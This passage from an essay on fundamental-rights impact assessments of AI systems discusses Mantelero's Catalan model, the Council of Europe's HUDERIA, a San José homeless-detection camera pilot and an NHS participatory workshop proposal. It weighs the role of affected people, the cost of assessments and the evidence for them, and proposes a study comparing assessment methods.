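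Mantelero's later work also relies on forms. His May 2026 guidance on ethics reviews of EU-funded research includes one questionnaire for researchers, another for the experts who review their projects, and a long annex of possible effects on rights. He points out that an educational robot could affect a child's freedom of thought and religion through the values it suggests. A robotics team might not think of that, but it could understand the example immediately. Giving reviewers a separate questionnaire is also sensible, because the researchers' answers then don't determine everything the reviewers look at.

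### What residents and patients know

The Catalan teams included lawyers, data protection officers and people who knew the systems. They recorded little involvement by the students, patients or employees those systems would affect. Mantelero and colleagues say only that involving such people can help judge likelihood and severity.

In 2024 the Council of Europe adopted HUDERIA, a voluntary human rights, democracy and rule of law impact assessment that gives consultation a more definite role. Its four parts are analysing the context, engaging the people with a stake in the system, assessing the risks, and planning how to deal with them. Like Mantelero's method, it considers how probable and how reversible a harm is. It also covers effects on democracy and the legal system, which a team can miss if it looks only at individual rights. But a public body can treat consultation as a formality under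 any method, and HUDERIA has no regulator to reject a poor assessment.

In San José, California, residents and Data & Society assessed a pilot of street cameras with software that detected tents and vehicles people were living in. An engineer can measure how often the software mistakes an empty van for somebody's home, but a correct detection could do more harm than a mistaken one. The person in the van may get help if the city sends an outreach worker, but if the city has the van towed, that person may lose their home and the medicine and documents inside.

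Someone who has lived in a vehicle would know to ask which of these happens, and might also know that people would respond to the cameras by moving somewhere darker or further from a clinic. Any form should include a question about what the city does after a detection. Such moves are harder to learn about from officials, who may not know where people went.

Residents don't all have the same interests. A family in a nearby house may want the city to find tents sooner, while a person in one of the tents may want it to stop looking. Both are affected, but only the person in the tent could lose their home. The choice of participants can therefore influence the result as much as the choice of questions. People without a fixed address are among the hardest to invite, so an open meeting would probably attract mostly the neighbours. Paying participants for their time and meeting them where they already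 go for help would make the group more representative.

In 2022, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, proposed another way of involving people, for a planned National Health Service collection of medical images. Developers who wanted to use the images would first write down the possible harms and benefits of their project. They would discuss these with patients and members of the public at a workshop, and revise their assessment. A committee would use the revised assessment to help decide whether to give them access to the images. Developers would publish the assessment and update it later.

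This proposal has two advantages over an ordinary consultation. Participants see the developers' account of the harms, so they have something specific to criticise. The health service also controls data that the developers need, so it can refuse access if they ignore a serious objection. A welfare office could get similar power by holding the workshop before it signs a contract for its fraud model.

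Patients can't do the whole assessment either. They might know that travelling to a second scan costs a day's wages, but not whether the model's error rate is unusually high. They might also trust a developer too much if the developer explains things well. A doctor or statistician with no connection to the project could help them, as long as the expert didn't do most of the talking.

### Time, scarce experts and missing evidence

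Mantelero and colleagues estimate that people with the right experience can complete the first round in two or three three-hour meetings, though the Catalan teams also had help from a rights specialist and from one another. With four people at each meeting, that is 24 to 36 hours of staff time, about the same as a Dutch rights discussion with six people. This is modest for a system that predicts how patients will respond to cancer treatment, but a lot for each of a hundred minor tools. Recruiting affected people, checking data and interviewing staff would take additional time.

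Experts are also scarce. Mantelero told APDCAT that "very few" people had the right knowledge, and recommended training data protection officers, who already know how to run an assessment. But ENNHRI worries about organisations simply handing these officers the job. The student case offers some support for this worry, since the team noted that data protection officers tend to put data protection first because the law regulates it in such detail. Training could include cases where the main harm is unrelated to personal data, such as a reading tool that keeps a child on easy books.

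The Catalan government and the Croatian and Basque data protection authorities had adopted the model by June 2025, according to APDCAT's *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2025 Entry Form* (2025). This shows that public bodies find it usable, but not that it prevents harm. APDCAT was competing for an award, so it had reason to describe the model favourably. Mantelero worked with a European Parliament negotiator's team on the proposal that became Article 27, led the group that developed the Catalan model, and helped to report its results. He probably understands the law's purpose better than almost anybody, but someone else should evaluate the method.

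Some of the strongest evidence may be unpublished, because Mantelero and colleagues left out several cases for confidentiality, including some where the assessment significantly affected the system's design. They don't present the published cases as best practice, which is fair, since the project set out to learn whether organisations could use the method. It didn't compare the method with a questionnaire, and there is very little evidence elsewhere on whether experts find more serious harms than people filling in a good questionnaire.

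A direct comparison wouldn't be difficult. Three groups of officers could assess the same systems using the Commission's questionnaire, one alone, one with a rights expert, and one with both a rights expert and interviews with people the systems affect. Comparing the groups' costs and the serious harms they found would show what the expert and the interviews each add, and what each costs. APDCAT has already invited organisations to submit new systems for its network to analyse, so it could begin with those.
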